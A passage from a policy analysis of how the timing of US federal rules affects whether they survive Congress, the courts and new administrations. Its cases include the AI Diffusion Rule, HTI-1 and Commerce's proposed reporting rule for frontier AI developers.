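*Ohio* also makes it riskier for an agency to state, without giving reasons, that the rest of a rule can stand if a court strikes down part of it. According to Revesz, Biden administration agencies wrote much fuller explanations from 2023 of which parts of their rules could work alone. An agency in a hurry could easily leave out such an explanation.

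If comments persuade an agency to change its plan, the final rule must still be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people could have seen the change coming and commented on it. EPA once proposed to require state regulators to check that each factory's permit included adequate pollution monitoring, then adopted the opposite position in the final rule. In *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit threw out the final rule, calling it a "surprise switcheroo". An agency that makes such a change in November of a presidential election year has no time for a second proposal before the January inauguration.

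Courts generally defer to an agency on technical estimates of costs and benefits. Brookings' *Better economic analysis can reduce regulators' litigation risk* (2019) explains that they defer less when the agency leaves out a whole category of costs, benefits or alternatives. They also look more closely if the statute tells the agency what to weigh. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against EPA's limits on toxic emissions from power plants. Congress had told the agency to regulate the emissions if doing so was "appropriate and necessary", and EPA had not considered cost when it decided that this test was met.

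The quality of the analysis matters most when an agency relies on it openly. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) examined 126 large rules proposed between 2008 and 2013, and courts later overturned 23 of them at least in part. Trained reviewers scored each rule's economic analysis from 0 to 20. Where the agency explained how it had used the analysis, rules with higher scores lost less often. Where it didn't, scores and losses were unrelated. An agency with a weak analysis might therefore do better to say little about it, although *Michigan* makes that harder. The study shows a correlation, and it counts a rule as overturned whatever the court's reason.

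Agencies that skip public comment on a rule often analyze it poorly too. The Mercatus Center's *Rushed Regulation Reform* describes the analyses behind a set of health care rules from 2010 and seven Homeland Security interim final rules from 2003 to 2007 as "seriously incomplete". The health care analyses put no dollar value on benefits and often underestimated costs by hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

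Agencies often get away with these shortcuts. Raso (2019), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found that agencies skipped the normal procedures for more than 90 percent of rules when a lawsuit was unlikely, and less often as the threat grew. Even when somebody sued, courts did not consistently enforce the requirements. Bils, Carroll and Rothenberg (2020), in *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures*, note that courts typically accept agencies' claims to be exempt from notice and comment. But large AI companies can afford lawyers, so an agency should expect them to sue over any frontier rule they strongly oppose.

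### Why a vague statute costs more since 2024

Under *Chevron* (1984), if a law was silent or ambiguous on a question, courts accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, and Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, though lawyers disagree about how often it has done so.

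Suppose a law lets an agency require reports from makers of "critical technology" without defining the term, and the agency requires them from developers of AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Before 2024, a court that found the term ambiguous would have accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. A developer can now win by persuading the judge that another reading is better.

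A last-minute rule that finds a new meaning in an old statute is at a particular disadvantage in court. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice John Roberts described how earlier courts had respected interpretations that agencies adopted soon after a law passed and then kept, and the rule's new interpretation meets neither condition. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress if it claims a new power in an old law and uses it to transform what it regulates. Critics of the AI reporting proposal made a similar objection to its use of the Defense Production Act. Revesz shows that agencies have responded to such objections by describing earlier rules that used the same power in similar ways. Researching those rules takes time.

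Losing in court over the meaning of a statute also does more lasting damage than it used to. Under *Chevron*, an agency could sometimes lose and later adopt a different reading of the same ambiguous words. Now the court's reading will usually stand until a higher court or Congress changes it. If a rushed rule leaves an agency with a weak case, a loss could therefore close off a power that a later administration wanted to use.

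Researchers disagree about how much deference affected results. According to an analysis by the law professor Christopher Walker, agencies won 77 percent of the time when courts applied *Chevron*, 56 percent when courts gave the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved, and 39 percent when courts gave the agency's view no weight. But judges may have chosen the test that suited the result they wanted.

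Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used language models to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published federal court decisions going back to 1875. He found no consistent link between the deference rules in force and how often agencies won. He suggests that courts lack the staff to examine most cases from scratch, and that judges who care about a case can reach the result they want under any rule. Stiglitz acknowledges that if agencies took bolder positions when courts were more deferential, their win rate could have stayed the same even though deference was helping them. He also cannot measure the effect of *Loper Bright* because the decision is too recent.

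Even if agencies' average win rate in court barely changes, relying on a bold reading of an old law is probably riskier than it used to be. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025) makes this point about the second Trump administration's repeals, which have relied on sweeping legal arguments. Judges still defer to agencies on technical facts, so a rule based on a detailed record is better protected than one based on a legal theory.

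### When the new administration won't defend the rule

If the presidency changes hands during a lawsuit, the agency's new leaders take over the defense of a rule they may dislike. They can stop defending it, drop arguments they disagree with, or ask the court to put the case on hold while they reconsider the rule. If a lower court has struck the rule down, they can choose not to appeal. In March 2025 the SEC voted to stop defending its rules on climate disclosure.

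The new leadership can even ask the court to strike the rule down, as EPA's did with the agency's 2021 rule on scientific studies. EPA had extended the comment period, held a hearing and published a revised proposal, as Balla and colleagues note. It then published the final rule on January 6, 2021 and put it into effect the same day, arguing that it only concerned internal procedure. On January 27 a federal judge in Montana ruled that the rule had wider effects and needed the usual 30-day wait. His ruling also undermined the rule's legal basis, because EPA had relied on its authority over internal procedure. EPA's new leaders asked him to throw the rule out, and he did so on February 1.

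Finishing early reduces this risk, but less than one might expect. Revesz reports that the median case in the D.C. Circuit takes about a year from filing to decision. Some statutes allow 60 days to file, so a ruling could take about 14 months from publication. To get a ruling before January 20, 2029, an agency would have to publish a typical rule by about November 2027, or earlier to leave time for Supreme Court review. Litigation over a frontier AI rule might take longer, because many challenges go through a district court before they reach an appeals court.

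The Biden administration's April 2024 rules came out too late by this measure. The administration persuaded the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court not to pause three major power plant rules and an earlier methane rule, so companies had to keep preparing to comply while the lawsuits continued. But by January 2025, the D.C. Circuit had decided none of the challenges to the April environmental rules. It had heard argument on the greenhouse gas limits for power plants on December 6, and in February it put the case on hold at the Trump administration's request.

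Opponents can also wait to challenge a rule, because a company generally has six years to sue unless a statute sets a shorter deadline. Since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period has run from the date the rule first harms the company, so an AI developer founded in 2031 could challenge a 2028 rule under an administration that does not want to defend it.

States, companies or advocacy groups that support a rule can ask to join the case and defend it themselves. But if the government does not appeal, they must show the same kind of injury that groups challenging a delay must show, which could be hard for an AI safety group. New administrations defend some inherited rules. In 2025 the Trump administration defended a Biden rule on evaluating chemical risks, much as the FCC stood by its data breach rule.

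### How often agencies win

*Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) follows 278 legal challenges to executive agencies' rules, delays, repeals and guidance under the first Trump administration. The administration won 65 of them, or 23 percent, whereas agencies used to win about 70 percent of the time in court. Davis Noll counted an agency as losing if it withdrew an action after someone sued. Without those cases, the administration's win rate was 26 percent.

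Judges' politics explain part of this record. The administration won 45 percent of its cases before judges appointed by Republicans and 16 percent before judges appointed by Democrats. But earlier studies found that agencies won roughly 70 percent or more before judges from the president's own party.

Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, in *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, started with all 1,870 major rules issued between 1996 and the end of Trump's first term and looked for lawsuits against them. Only 397, about a fifth, were challenged. Courts had ruled on 320 of these and fully upheld 49 percent. The share ranged from 63 percent under Clinton to 31 percent under Trump. In early 2025 it was about 40 percent for Biden's rules, though many cases were still open. A rule counts as fully upheld only if every challenged part survives, which makes these figures look worse than those in older studies.

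The risk of a lawsuit depends heavily on the agency. Challengers took 76 percent of EPA's major rules to court, but only 18 percent of those from the Department of Health and Human Services. They have also become more selective about where they sue. Almost 40 percent of the challenges to Biden's major rules began in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, or one of its district courts.

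Supporters of the second Trump administration point to its success at the Supreme Court, and one quoted in Fox News' *Trump vows to end weaponization during visit to the DOJ* put its win rate there at "roughly 90%". He appeared to be counting rulings on emergency requests, which decide whether a policy can continue during a lawsuit and usually leave its legality for later.

### How much of the losing comes from haste

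Davis Noll recorded the grounds on which courts ruled against the Trump administration. The shares in the table add up to more than 100 percent because an agency can lose a case on several grounds.

| Ground for the loss | Number of losses | Share of losses in court | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency went beyond or against its statute | 117 | 63% | Rarely, since the same policy would still be unlawful |
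| The agency gave inadequate reasons | 78 | 42% | Sometimes |
| The agency skipped notice and comment | 26 | 14% | Usually |

These figures imply about 186 losses in court, of which roughly 69 involved no statutory violation. If the administration had won all 69 through better procedure and reasoning, its win rate in decided cases would have risen from 26 percent to about 53 percent, still well below 70 percent. Haste therefore probably explains less than half of the losses.

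The true share could be smaller, because more time doesn't always produce good reasons. Many of the rules Trump's agencies tried to repeal had official analyses showing that their benefits exceeded their costs. An agency repealing such a rule has to justify giving up those benefits, and a careful analysis may only confirm that the repeal does harm. On the other hand, some of the statutory losses came from hurried suspensions of inherited rules. The administration won only 6 percent of its cases over delaying rules.

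Davis Noll also tested whether inexperienced officials had cut corners early and then learned. Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* counted one win in 19 early challenges to deregulation. Davis Noll found that the overall win rate reached 25 percent for rules issued up to spring 2019 but ended at 23 percent, and that agencies were still losing late in the term for skipping public comment and giving weak reasons.

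This is good evidence that early haste doesn't explain everything, but it is weak evidence about midnight rules, because Davis Noll stopped collecting new cases on January 20, 2021, before courts had ruled on most of what agencies published after the 2020 election.

*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Mills, 2019) examines economically significant rules proposed over a four-year period. Those that agencies finished faster appeared more likely to lose when challenged in court. The link may not be entirely causal, since an administration tends to hurry the rules it cares about most, and those may also attract the most determined opponents.

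### The argument for rushing

Agencies often choose their timing deliberately, as Potter, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, argues. An outgoing administration that finishes a rule in December may know that the rule is weaker than it could have been and still think it worth publishing. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The next administration will not finish the proposal.
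2. A final rule has a real chance of surviving both Congress and the courts.
3. A final rule is harder for the next administration to remove than a proposal.
4. If the rule fails, nobody is worse off than if the agency had never issued it.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Revesz calls it "exceedingly unlikely" that a new administration would complete the agenda of a president from the other party. Security standards for model weights could be an exception if both parties support them.

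The second premise holds for most routine rules but is much less certain for contested ones. The third holds if the new administration has to go through a full repeal, but much less so if it can leave repeal to Congress or stop defending the rule in court.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If Congress cancels the rule, the reissue ban applies, and if a court rejects the agency's reading of its statute, later administrations may be bound by the court's reading. Rushing one rule also takes staff and White House attention from other rules.

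### An illustrative model

A small model shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Its probabilities are invented for illustration, and it assumes that the other party has won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

The value of having the rule is set at 1. An early, careful rule published before the lookback window opens has a 0.75 probability of surviving in court. A December rule has a 0.7 probability of escaping cancellation by Congress and, if it does, a 0.55 probability of surviving in court, for an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385. If the agency leaves the rule as a proposal, the next administration finishes it with probability 0.05.

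Let K be the cost of the reissue ban, measured in the same units, so that K = 1 means the ban does as much harm as the rule would do good. Congress cancels the December rule, and so triggers the ban, with probability 0.3. Rushing is therefore better than leaving the proposal unfinished if

0.385 − 0.3K > 0.05,

which is true when K is below about 1.1. Finishing early is better than either, whatever the value of K, but by December that option has gone.

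The result depends heavily on the chance of cancellation. The 2025 cancellation rate for major rules without lawsuit deadlines was about 2 in 100. At that rate, the December rule's chance of surviving rises to 0.98 × 0.55 = 0.539, and rushing is better unless K exceeds about 24.

| Chance that Congress cancels the December rule | Chance that it survives Congress and the courts | Rushing is better if K is below |
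|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.539 | 24.5 |
| 10% | 0.495 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.385 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 0.220 | 0.3 |

The 2 percent figure is probably too low for a disputed AI rule.

K is harder to estimate. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a later administration will want the same requirements, and a 60 percent chance that the courts will then apply the ban to them. K is then 0.3 times the ratio of the later rule's value to the December rule's. For K to exceed 1.1, the later rule would have to be worth almost four times as much as the December one. That is possible if AI systems are far more dangerous by then, or if the later rule would last much longer.

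The model leaves out several factors that would make rushing look worse. It assumes that a rule keeps its full value once it survives Congress and the courts, although the next administration could repeal it or stop enforcing it. If that happened to half of the surviving December rules, their value would fall from 0.385 to about 0.19, and rushing would be better only if K were below about 0.5. The model also omits the lasting effect of a bad court ruling and the chance that a hurried rule is worse, for instance because its computing threshold misses the most dangerous models.

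Other omitted factors favor rushing. A court might strike down only part of the rule, and Congress might cancel only one of several separate rules. Even a rule that lasts a few months could lead developers to build reporting systems that they keep using, but only if the compliance date arrives before the rule ends.

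## Repeal and non-enforcement of a rule already in force

Once a rule has outlasted the freeze memo, the lookback window and the lawsuits, a new administration that dislikes it still has two options. It can repeal the rule, which takes months or years and requires reasons that a court will accept. Or it can leave the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations and tell staff not to enforce it, which takes a single instruction.

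### What courts require of a repeal

The Supreme Court set the basic test for repealing a rule in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration repealed the order in October 1981, before any car had to comply, because most carmakers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach. Carmakers argued that judges should be as lenient with a repeal as with a decision not to regulate.

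The Court disagreed, holding that an agency must meet the same standard to drop a rule as to make one. The department had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags, and all nine justices agreed on that point. Four of them added that a change of president is a reasonable basis for reappraising a rule's costs and benefits, provided the agency stays within its statute and its evidence. The department issued a new requirement in 1984.

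*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made it somewhat easier for agencies to change policy. The FCC had begun to punish broadcasters for a single swear word after years of letting isolated ones pass. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but doesn't have to prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy.

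The first Trump administration failed this test, again by five to four, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). It had ended a program that protected about 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children from deportation. The Court accepted that the department could end the program, but found that it had not considered how people had planned their lives around it, or whether to keep the protection from deportation while withdrawing benefits such as work permits. The program began as a memo, so the ruling shows that the duty to give reasons covers more than formal rules.

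A 2027 rule might require AI developers to report thefts of model weights within three days, based on a finding that such thefts are common and often go unreported. New agency leaders in 2029 could justify repeal by saying that they give more weight to the cost of reporting, and under *Fox* that might need little explanation. If they said that thefts were rare, they would have to explain what had changed since the finding. Under *State Farm* they would also have to explain why a longer deadline would not solve the problem. An agency that writes specific findings into its original rule therefore makes the rule harder to repeal.

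### How long a repeal takes

The fastest possible repeal takes less time than the fastest possible new rule, because OIRA now has at most 28 days to review a repeal. Two 28-day reviews, two 17-day publication gaps, a comment period of 30 to 60 days and a final wait of 30 to 60 days add up to 150 to 210 days. An administration that took office on January 20, 2029 with a proposal already written could finish between mid-June and mid-August if it needed no time to answer comments.

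Repeals of contested rules have taken longer in practice. The Biden administration's spring 2024 push to finalize rules included EPA's greenhouse gas limits for cars. EPA proposed to repeal those limits in summer 2025 and finished in February 2026, about 13 months after the inauguration. In the first Trump administration, EPA took 29 months to repeal the Clean Power Plan, Obama's limits on carbon from power plants.

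An agency that doesn't have to take comments can repeal a rule faster. In April 2024 the Commerce Department tightened controls on exports of civilian firearms through an interim final rule. The department largely rescinded it on September 29, 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). That was 252 days after the inauguration. The rule had been issued too early to fall within the lookback window.

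Ordinary repeal doesn't trigger the reissue ban, so a later administration can bring the rule back if it can justify the change.

### The White House direction to skip comment

On April 9, 2025, President Trump tried to shorten the process much further with a memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*. It listed ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Ohio v. EPA*, and directed agencies to find rules that conflicted with them and repeal the clearly unlawful ones without notice and comment. The legal theory was that when an agency is only bringing its rules into line with the Court, comment is "unnecessary", which is one of the grounds for good cause.

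The theory works best where a court has already struck down the same rule. In most other cases, people disagree about whether the rule conflicts with the decision, and public comment is meant for such questions. *Loper Bright* is a weak basis for automatic repeals because Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the ruling did not reopen earlier cases decided under *Chevron*. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Consumer Energy Council of America v. FERC* (1982), holding that an agency could not skip comment on a repeal by saying that its own rule had been defective. Judges review each repeal separately, so the memo gives an agency no defense.

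Agencies seem to have understood the risk. In May 2025 the Energy Department issued a batch of repeals as direct final rules, which take effect unless someone objects, and postponed several after receiving objections. EPA, which badly wanted its repeal of the car limits to survive in court, took public comment first.

### Why non-enforcement is hard to challenge

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the courts to make the Food and Drug Administration act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, because an agency has to choose how to use limited staff and money. It left open an exception for an agency that adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties under the statute.

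Few challengers get to argue the exception, because they must first show an injury, as they must when an agency delays a rule. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue to force more immigration arrests.

Agencies can limit enforcement of a rule to different degrees. When the Justice Department's rule on bulk transfers of personal data took effect in April 2025, the department said that until July 8 it would not prioritize civil cases against companies making a good-faith effort to comply. A limited grace period like this helps companies adjust, but Commerce went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule a month later.

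### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced AI chips. Miller & Chevalier describe three tiers of countries, in which close allies were exempt, a middle tier could expect approval, and China and similar countries could expect refusal. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, published it as an interim final rule five days before Trump's inauguration.

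| Date | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the rule, already in effect since January 13 | 0 |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump takes office | 5 |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule | 118 |
| May 15, 2025 | Main compliance date | 120 |
| February 26, 2026 | Commerce sends a draft replacement to OIRA | 407 |
| March 13, 2026 | Commerce withdraws the draft | 422 |
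| May 12, 2026 | GAO decides that the non-enforcement policy is itself a rule | 482 |
| November 19, 2026 | A new interim final rule rescinds most of it | 673 |

The rule remained in the regulations for 673 days, and for the last 555 of them Commerce had a policy of not enforcing it. Commerce announced this policy two days before the main compliance date, so the government never enforced the main requirements.

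Commerce called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The law firm Reed Smith expected a formal notice in the Federal Register to follow, and that notice took 18 months to appear.

Commerce could have rescinded the rule within weeks, because export control rules are exempt from notice and comment, so procedure doesn't explain the delay. The hard part was agreeing on a replacement. The February 2026 draft included a possible requirement that foreign countries invest in US data centers or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more, Freifeld reported for Reuters. A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration.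 Commerce also had to decide which parts of the rule to keep, because it had intended from the start to rescind only "portions" of it, according to a regulatory agenda entry quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

#### What GAO decided

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) considered the two parts of the announcement separately. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out. Commerce had itself been vague about the rescission's status, describing it as "announced" in one version of its press release and "initiated" in another.

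GAO concluded that the instruction not to enforce, by contrast, was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce argued that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO answered that the policy was definite, applied to every company and had future effect, and that it "effectively sets aside" the rule's licensing and reporting requirements. GAO also found that none of the Act's exceptions applied. It relied partly on its January 2026 decision about the National Credit Union Administration, which had announced in a press statement that certain credit unions no longer had to report their overdraft fee income. An agency that dropped a reporting requirement for AI developers in the same way would probably be issuing a rule too.

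GAO's decision had little practical force, because GAO can't order an agency to enforce anything and Trump could have vetoed any resolution against the policy. The decision would matter more if different parties or people controlled Congress and the presidency, for instance if a new president inherited a non-enforcement policy and wanted a ban on repeating it. A resolution would add only that ban, since the new president could end the policy without Congress.

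#### What companies faced in the meantime

Because the rule stayed in force, companies that ignored it took a legal risk. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted in May 2026 that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A company that shipped chips in June 2025 without a license the rule required could in principle face a case until June 2030, well into the next president's term. The company would have a good defense, since Commerce had announced that it would not enforce the rule. Still, a company worried about the next administration had some reason to keep checking its exports against the rule.

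The announcement also cast doubt on controls that Commerce wanted to keep. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations. Wise, Leonard and Young (2026) explain in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* that when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, more than a year later, BIS confirmed that it did.

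Commerce paused another rule more clearly. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any business at least half owned by a listed one, then agreed to suspend the change during trade talks with China. That November it published a one-year stay in the Federal Register, so companies knew what they had to do and until when.

#### What replaced it

The rule of November 19, 2026 took effect on the day of publication, with comments open until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule removed several license exceptions and the export control on model weights. The rule kept both an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of controls on foreign chips made with American technology.

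It also added a license requirement for exporters who send advanced chips to a foreign data center that they know will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Since 2009 BIS had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a second law firm analysis. The AI Diffusion Rule had also tried to limit China's use of offshore data centers, so the administration that abandoned the rule later adopted one of its aims, with a different method.

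Events outside the rulemaking process seem to have forced the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement.

Democrats could use the fast track in 2027 to pass a resolution against the November rule, though Trump would presumably veto it. They may not want to, because although the resolution would restore the AI Diffusion Rule, it would also remove the new controls on data centers that serve Chinese companies.

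### Other technology rules from the same weeks

Other technology rules issued within about three weeks of the AI Diffusion Rule fared very differently from it, so its failure does not prove that a rule issued days before an inauguration is bound to fail. Congress could have cancelled all of these rules through the lookback window in 2025, but it cancelled none.

| Rule | Issued | What it does | What the new administration did |
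|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department bulk data rule | December 26, 2024 | Restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries | Kept it and let every part take effect |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 15, 2025 | Licenses AI chips and model weights worldwide | Refused to enforce it, then rescinded most of it |
| Chip due diligence rule | January 16, 2025 | Makes chip factories check who they are working for | Kept it, extended a deadline and later tightened it |
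| Connected vehicle rule | January 2025 | Bars certain Chinese-linked software and hardware from cars | Kept it and applied it |
| FCC network security ruling | January 2025 | Required phone companies to secure their networks against intruders | Reversed it in November 2025 |

The closest comparison is between the AI Diffusion Rule and the chip due diligence rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued both, one day apart, as interim final rules under the same export control law, but only the due diligence rule survived. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents that rule as a response to requests from the public, and the rule explained how chip factories could comply with existing controls. The AI Diffusion Rule drew protests from industry and from US allies. In April 2026 the Trump administration published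 a new rule that moved one of the due diligence rule's deadlines, and in November it narrowed the ways in which factories could clear a chip.

The bulk data rule survived even though it began with a Biden executive order. Trump revoked many of Biden's orders but not this one, and a law professor told TechTarget that it was a priority for the new administration. The rule also rests on a national emergency that Trump declared in 2019. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page now lists it alongside Trump's policies on foreign investment and Iran.

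Keeping a rule is easier than enforcing it. LexBlog noted near the end of 2025 that the department had not published any enforcement actions under the bulk data rule. Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026) write in *Act before the notice arrives* that enforcement is active, but the cases they cite are private lawsuits.

Those lawsuits show how a rule can have effect without agency enforcement. A federal wiretapping law lets one party to a communication consent to its interception, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Plaintiffs argue that sending data to Chinese-linked companies in breach of the bulk data rule counts as such a purpose, so consent is no defense. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois allowed one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*, to go forward, but the theory is untested beyond that early stage. If it succeeds, companies that break the rule would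 still risk being sued even if a future administration stopped enforcing it.

The connected vehicle rule's software restrictions start with 2027 models and its hardware restrictions with 2030 models (Ma, 2026, *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*). The rule has prompted Ford to ask Commerce for permission to keep importing its Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China (AsiaOne, 2026, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*). In early December 2026, members of both parties agreed on a bill that would ban vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with the first bans starting in January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*).

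Hostility to China doesn't explain every case. The FCC issued its ruling after Chinese hackers broke into several American phone networks, but the commission's new majority still reversed it. The ruling put new duties on American phone companies, which opposed it, and the AI Diffusion Rule limited where American chipmakers could sell. The bulk data and connected vehicle rules also cost American companies money, but they target dealings with foreign adversaries. Five rules are too few to establish a pattern, but among these five, political support clearly mattered more than a few days' difference in timing.

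### A rule finished early

If political preference matters that much, finishing a rule early should protect it less than its sponsors hope. The best test of this in AI policy is the Department of Health and Human Services' HTI-1 rule. The department released it in December 2023 and published it on January 9, 2024.

HTI-1 applies to developers of certified health record software, which most American hospitals use. If the software includes a predictive tool, such as one that warns of sepsis, the developer must let doctors see 31 pieces of information about it. These include what data trained the tool, how the developer tested it and whether anyone checked that it was fair to different groups of patients. Developers had to comply by January 1, 2025.

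The schedule was close to ideal. The rule was published seven months before the Congressional Review Act's lookback window opened, so Congress could no longer use the act's fast-track procedure to overturn it. The compliance date fell 19 days before the inauguration, so a freeze memo could not delay the requirement. In December 2025 the department nevertheless proposed to remove it, as part of a rule that would cut more than half of the certification requirements for health software. Developers must still comply in the meantime.

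Finishing the rule early still made a difference. By the time of the proposal, the requirement had bound developers for almost a year, while the AI Diffusion Rule's main requirements never did. The department also had to publish its reasons and invite objections. But an early date prevents only the quick ways of undoing a rule, not the slow one. The firearms export rule and the greenhouse gas limits for cars were also finished outside the window, and both were gone by the end of February 2026.

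### Whether companies defend rules they have already paid for

Advocates of early rules often also argue that companies lose interest in repeal once they have spent money to comply, and that some will even oppose it because it would help rivals that have not spent the money. The record offers support for this, but only under certain conditions.

The best example is EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The Supreme Court ruled against EPA in 2015, in *Michigan v. EPA*, but by then most plants had installed equipment to comply or were about to. The D.C. Circuit left the limits in force while EPA corrected its reasoning. When the first Trump administration reconsidered the rule, the power companies' trade association asked it to keep the limits because the industry had already spent more than $18 billion. In 2020 EPA withdrew the legal finding behind the rule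 but kept the limits. In 2025 EPA proposed to repeal stricter limits adopted in 2024, which many plants had not yet paid to meet, and again left the 2012 limits in place.

Many power companies had reason to worry about a repeal because state regulators let them recover the cost of equipment from customers, and a repeal might have encouraged challenges to those charges. Coal mining companies had no such costs to recover and wanted the rule repealed.

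Firms may still oppose a rule after spending money to comply with it. The Labor Department's 2016 rule on retirement advice required advisers to act in their clients' best interest. A Deloitte study for the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, estimated that firms had spent about $4.7 billion preparing for the rule. The association continued its lawsuit, and in 2018 the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down. The Trump administration did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The firms could not recover what they had spent either way, but the rule would have continued to limit their earnings from commissions.

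Companies can also disagree with one another. When the first Trump administration loosened fuel economy standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California in 2019 to keep improving, while General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration in court.

These cases suggest that companies' past spending protects a rule when most of its cost comes at the start and they would gain little from repeal. Requirements to secure model weights might fit that description, because a developer that had already built stronger defenses would save little by dismantling them and might want competitors to face the same expense. Quarterly reporting requirements fit it poorly, because they cost little to set up and repeal would end both the work and the exposure.

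Timing matters here through the compliance date. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare, and the inauguration came five days into that period. Companies that expected a repeal had good reason to wait before spending money. Developers covered by HTI-1 had complied before the new president arrived, but their spending did not stop the department from proposing removal. Ford's request for a license is also ambiguous evidence. The company is adapting to the connected vehicle rule rather than fighting it, but the rule also keeps Chinese competitors out of the American market, which would give Ford a reason to support it even if compliance had cost nothing.

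## The frontier AI reporting rule proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department's reporting rule for frontier AI never took effect because the department ran out of time to finish it. Commerce had a president's order supporting the rule, a legal power it had long used for surveys, and at most 15 companies to regulate. By contrast, the health department's HTI-1 rule bound software developers for almost a year before the department proposed to drop most of it.

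### What developers would have had to report

The proposal published in the Federal Register covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. It included universities and nonprofits as well as companies, but not foreign developers with no US presence.

Either of two activities would have triggered the duty to report, including plans for the next six months:

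- training an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations
- acquiring, building or coming to possess a computing cluster that can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second, with machines networked at more than 300 gigabits per second

A cluster right at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum, and at a third of it the run would take about five weeks. The cluster trigger therefore covered hardware that could produce a reportable model within weeks, even if the owner was a cloud provider that trained no models itself.

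Commerce believed all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded either threshold.

A company would email Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a list of its reportable activities by the 15th of April, July, October and January. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to a request for clarification. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

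BIS's questions had to cover four topics:

- training activities, and how the company protects them from attack
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company secures them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company did about them
- any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

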